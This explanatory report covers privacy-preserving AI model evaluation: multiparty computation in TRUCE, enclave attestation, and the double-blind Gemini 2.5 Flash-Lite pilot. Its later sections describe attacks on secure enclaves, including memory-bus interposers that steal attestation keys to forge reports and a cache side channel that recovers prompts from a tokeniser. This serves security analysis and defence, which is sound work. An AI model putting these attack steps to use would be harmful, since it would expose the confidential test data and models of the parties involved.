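TRUCE, which Rajore and colleagues built in 2024, lets a data provider and a model owner choose whom to trust. It offers three existing arrangements, in which someone can read another party's test data or model, and two new ones. In the first new arrangement, both owners send the test data and model encrypted to an enclave, which decrypts them internally and runs the test. In the second, the owners' own machines run the test together using MPC.

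A test starts only when both owners agree to it. The platform then issues certificates for that one test, which the machines use to identify each other, and publishes the result on a leaderboard.

### How two parties multiply secret numbers

TRUCE uses Microsoft's EzPC software for MPC. Both parties need to know the model's architecture (the sequence and size of its layers), but only the model owner knows the weights.

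Suppose the data provider's input is 3, the model owner's weight is 2 and all arithmetic wraps around at 17. Before the test, each party receives a random mask, 9 for the data provider and 11 for the model owner. The product of the masks is 99, which wraps around to 14. Neither party is allowed to know this product, so each gets a random-looking share of it, 10 and 4, adding up to 14.

| Party | Sends | Then computes | Share of the answer |
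|---|---|---|---|
| Data provider | 3 + 9 = 12 | 3 × 13 + 10 = 49 | 15 |
| Model owner | 2 + 11 = 13 | 4 − 11 × 12 = −128 | 8 |

The data provider multiplies its input by the masked weight and adds its share of the product. The model owner multiplies its mask by the masked input and subtracts the result from its own share. The two final shares add up to 23, which wraps around to 6, the value of 3 × 2. Each party has seen only one masked number from the other, which could stand for any value because the mask is random.

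The result stays split between the parties, so they can use it in the next step without either learning it. To add two split numbers, each party adds its own shares. To multiply them, the parties use a slightly longer version of the exchange above.

ReLU and similar functions need a different technique, called function secret sharing. The parties reveal a masked value and look it up in a table of the function's outputs. The table has been shifted by the mask in advance and split into two random-looking tables, one for each party, whose entries add up to the original's. If the hidden value is −2 and the mask is 6, both parties see 4. They might find 9 and 8 at position 4 of their tables, which add up to 0 modulo 17, the ReLU of −2. In practice, each party holds a short key that lets it compute any entry of its table.

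The masks and keys can come from a helper that both sides trust not to collude with the other, or the parties can prepare them themselves with a slower protocol. Rajore and colleagues don't give a separate time for this preparation.

SecSV relied on two servers not to combine their shares. With EzPC, the two parties are the data provider and the model owner, and each has a good reason to keep its shares private. However, EzPC assumes that both parties are honest-but-curious, and it doesn't stop the model owner from entering the weights of a different model.

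### Less computing, far more data

Rajore and colleagues tested the methods on Azure virtual machines, each with one Nvidia H100 graphics processor. MPC used two of these machines, connected at 24 gigabits per second. The times are averages over ten samples, with 100 tokens per sample for the language models. Airavata is a Hindi language model, and IndicXNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence implies another. The last column is the MPC time multiplied by the number of samples.

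| Model and test set | Samples | Plain time per sample | Enclave | MPC | Data exchanged with MPC | Full test with MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.37 ms | 1.61 ms | 1.3 s | 1,442 GB | 40 min |
| Airavata, IndicXNLI | 5,010 | 8.32 ms | 8.45 ms | 12.2 s | 75,711 GB | 17 h |
| Llama2-7B, LAMBADA | 5,153 | 52.98 ms | 53.54 ms | 12.3 s | 198,997 GB | 18 h |
| VGG-16, ImageNet images | 10,000 | 0.55 ms | 0.58 ms | 0.33 s | 3,167 GB | 55 min |

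These figures date from 2024 and don't show what newer MPC protocols can do. Even so, the LAMBADA run would use about 35 hours of H100 time across the two machines, while the fastest homomorphic encryption of a similar model in 2026 would need about 135. MPC was 230 to 1,460 times slower than plain runs.

The transfer could cost much more than the computing. At illustrative prices of $3 an hour for each H100 and 5 cents per gigabyte transferred, the computing for the LAMBADA run would cost about $105, while moving its 199,000 gigabytes between two companies would cost about $10,000. The transfer would take 18 days over a connection of one gigabit per second. Putting both machines in the same data centre would avoid the slow connection, but the data centre's operator could then read both halves of every secret.

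Generating a written answer makes this worse because the two machines must exchange data throughout the computation of every new token. Homomorphic encryption avoids this repeated exchange.

The enclave added 1 to 2 percent to the running time of the two larger language models, 5 percent for VGG-16 and 18 percent for BERT-Base. The difference was always less than a millisecond per sample, which matters only for a very fast model. Rajore and colleagues report no accuracy figures for any of the private runs. An enclave runs the unaltered model, so its score should match that of a non-private run. MPC normally rounds numbers and approximates some functions, which may change the score slightly.

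### Checking a test that outsiders can't read

Secret questions can be badly written or have wrong answers, and outsiders wouldn't notice. Rajore and colleagues suggest letting an auditor inspect a random sample. If at least 5 percent of a large benchmark's questions were bad, the chance of a sample of 100 missing all of them would be at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. The data provider would have to reveal those 100 questions to the auditor.

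A dishonest data provider could show the auditor good questions and then use others in the test. To prevent this, providers would publish a commitment to the whole benchmark before the audit. With MPC, they would then need a zero-knowledge proof that the test used the committed questions. This is easier with an enclave, which can read the questions and check them against the commitment directly.

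### How an enclave proves what it is running

An enclave is useful only if the data provider can verify it remotely before sending anything. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how this check, called attestation, works.

The manufacturer burns a secret into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from it. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. When the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next layer before handing control to it. The chip signs a report that contains these hashes and a public key that the enclave has just generated.

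The data provider sends a random number that must appear in the report, so nobody can reuse an old report. The provider then checks the signature and compares the hashes with the values it expects. If everything matches, it encrypts the questions so that only this enclave can read them.

A hash shows that the enclave runs a certain program but not what the program does. The data provider therefore needs the source code and a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the code gets the same file and hash. The lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode, are closed-source, so the data provider has to trust Intel or AMD for those.

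The attestation report covers the software but not the weights, which are loaded later, so attestation alone doesn't stop a company from substituting another model. The approved code could publish a hash of the weights to be checked later against the public service, as in the proofs of South and colleagues.

### The double-blind test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google had let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its proprietary models, on secret prompts in an enclave. The first set of prompts came from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran the test. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model with its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

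The MLCommons prompts, which no model had ever processed, came from the reserve set of its AILuminate benchmark. They covered topics such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The test ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor, which used Intel's TDX enclave technology, and one H100 in its confidential mode. PySyft, an open-source program from the nonprofit OpenMined, coordinated the parties.

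Trask and colleagues describe the procedure as follows:

1. One party starts the enclave and pays for it. This party can switch the enclave off but has no other privileges.
2. Both parties request an attestation report and check it.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, each party first uploads a mock version of its model or questions for the other to practise on.
4. The model owner uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The other side uploads the prompts and the evaluation code.
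5. Each party reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both have approved.
6. The enclave runs the code and sends the results to the recipients the parties chose in advance. Then it shuts down.

Code can also be a trade secret, so either party may black out parts of it. A tool then checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, such as the one that adds two arrays in PyTorch, a standard AI library. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave.

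In the AILuminate test, AVERI decrypted the model's answers and had its staff judge them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the answers.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5 percent, but this figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not from the pilot. They don't report the model's scores, the number of prompts or the running time. The low overhead is plausible, since Rajore and colleagues measured 1 to 2 percent for models of about 7 billion parameters on the same type of processor.

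Most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. An earlier, much smaller trial showed the same pattern. In 2024, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, tested the procedure with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, using GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of real secrets. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which transferring the data and running the model took 71 seconds.

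The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed in March 2026 to work with OpenMined on private evaluations (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). The largest models are harder to evaluate this way because they need many processors, and Trask and colleagues have yet to extend the system to such clusters. According to the report on the 2024 trial, the timing of messages between processors could reveal information about the model.

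### What AVERI could not verify

Trask and colleagues acknowledge three gaps in the Gemini pilot:

- Gemini's code used Google's own functions as well as open-source ones, and replacing them would have taken too much work. AVERI therefore couldn't inspect all of the code or check it against the approved list. It knew this and accepted the setup.
- Google publishes the source code and expected hashes of the enclave's operating system, but outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds because they include private signing keys.
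- Google's services signed and verified the attestation report.

The first gap is serious because, as Trask and colleagues explain, untrusted hidden code in an enclave could copy the other party's data and send it out. The other two gaps mean that AVERI depended on Google, which also owned the model and the data centre, to confirm what the enclave was running. Nothing suggests that Google abused this position, but AVERI had to trust the company whose model was being tested in several ways that the method is meant to make unnecessary.

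Some of this is easy to improve. The 2024 trial ran on Microsoft's cloud, which belonged to neither side. A data provider could also insist on a model written entirely with open-source functions, though a company might have to rewrite much of its software.

### What an enclave asks the data provider to trust

Homomorphic encryption keeps the questions hidden even if the evaluator's hardware is completely untrustworthy, whereas an enclave holds them in readable form inside someone else's processor.

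According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's enclave technology, users must trust that AMD has built no backdoors into the chip, kept its root keys safe and written firmware without exploitable flaws. They must also trust that AMD's key service supplies authentic certificates and that whoever houses the machine will not physically attack it.

### Reading the memory bus

Physical attacks on enclaves turned out to be much cheaper than many users had assumed. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on current Intel and AMD server processors that costs less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the price of equipment for such an attack at about $170,000. The researchers placed a device called an interposer between a memory module and its slot and recorded the encrypted data passing through.

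The attack works because server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. An attacker who can't decrypt anything can still see when a value repeats.

This is enough to steal a signing key. To sign an attestation report, the processor picks a secret one-time number and works through it a few bits at a time. Each group of bits determines which entry the processor fetches from a table in memory. With groups of two bits, the table has four entries, numbered 0 to 3. The attacker first learns which ciphertext belongs to which entry. If the processor then fetches entries 1, 3 and 2, the secret number must contain the bits 01, 11 and 10. Anyone who knows the whole number can compute the signing key from the finished signature.

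Chuang and colleagues could use a stolen Intel key to forge attestation reports for software running without any protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a report from a different computer. A company whose model is being tested could do the same. The data provider would see a valid signature and the right hashes, and would send its questions to an ordinary machine that stores them.

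Trask and colleagues write that a cloud company could not recover an enclave's data even by physically inspecting the memory, and that breaking the guarantees would require colluding with the chip's manufacturer. The attack contradicts this, because whoever has the machine can carry it out alone. It takes about three minutes and requires control of the operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. A data centre's owner normally has that control.

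Two other attacks from 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, targeted older DDR4 memory with devices costing between $50 and $1,000, according to the test equipment maker Keysight (2025). WireTap only observes memory traffic, while Battering RAM makes several memory addresses point to the same physical location, which lets the attacker extract secrets.

The manufacturers have not promised a fix. In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats that its enclaves are not meant to protect against such physical attacks. AMD gives the same reason for planning no countermeasures in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that a microcode update can't change the encryption in existing processors.

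In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) doesn't expect new hardware to solve the problem soon. An older Intel enclave for personal computers resisted this kind of attack by encrypting the same data differently on every write, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it was slow.

### Proving where the machine is

Until the hardware changes, a data provider can require a machine in a well-guarded place. Ordinary attestation shows that a chip is genuine but not who has it. In Sakurai's system, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identification number of each of its processors. The data provider checks that the number in the attestation evidence matches the certified one, which takes a few milliseconds. Evidence from an attacker's own machine contains a different number and fails the check.

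Intel and AMD offer similar schemes. Intel's lets any owner vouch for their own machines but covers only Intel processors, while AMD's is meant for cloud companies. Sakurai's scheme works with Intel and AMD processors and with an Arm design.

All these schemes assume that the organisation vouching for the machine is trustworthy. Sakurai excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. In the Gemini pilot, such a certificate would have shown that the processor was in a Google data centre, where Google, the company under test, could reach it. The certificate would be more useful if an independent cloud company housed the machine.

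*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip, its memory and a small supervising processor in a tamper-proof enclosure that erases its keys if anyone tries to open it. An attacker would then have no place to insert an interposer. The paper lists mutually private evaluations of AI models among the uses, but expects that early versions may have to compromise on security.

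### Attacks that need no physical access

A malicious host can also spy on an enclave with software alone. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) recovered prompts from language models running under Intel TDX, the technology in the Gemini pilot, by watching which parts of memory the enclave used.

Before a language model can process a prompt, a program called a tokeniser looks up each token (a word or part of a word) in a large table. The host can't read the table's encrypted contents, but it can temporarily block pages of memory and see which one the enclave tries to access. It then checks the processor's cache to narrow the location to 64 bytes. The table's layout is public, so the sequence of locations reveals the tokens. This happens on the main processor before the model starts, so encrypting the graphics processor's memory doesn't prevent it.

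The attack worked on all three generations of Intel server processors that Hornetz and colleagues tested. Intel's security promises also exclude this kind of leak. As a defence, Hornetz and colleagues built a tokeniser whose memory accesses look the same for every input, and found the slowdown acceptable for Llama 3.2's 128,000-token vocabulary. A data provider could also avoid this leak by tokenising the questions itself, if the model owner shares the tokeniser. Trask and colleagues don't mention any defence against such an attack in the Gemini pilot.

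*Insecure Despite Proven Updated (2026)* presents a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. With that secret, an attacker could make a vulnerable machine appear fully updated.

A data provider can reject processor models with known flaws, but it can't take back questions that have already leaked. The 2025 attacks worked on machines whose attestation reports showed they were fully up to date, so a careful check on the day of the test would not have revealed the danger.
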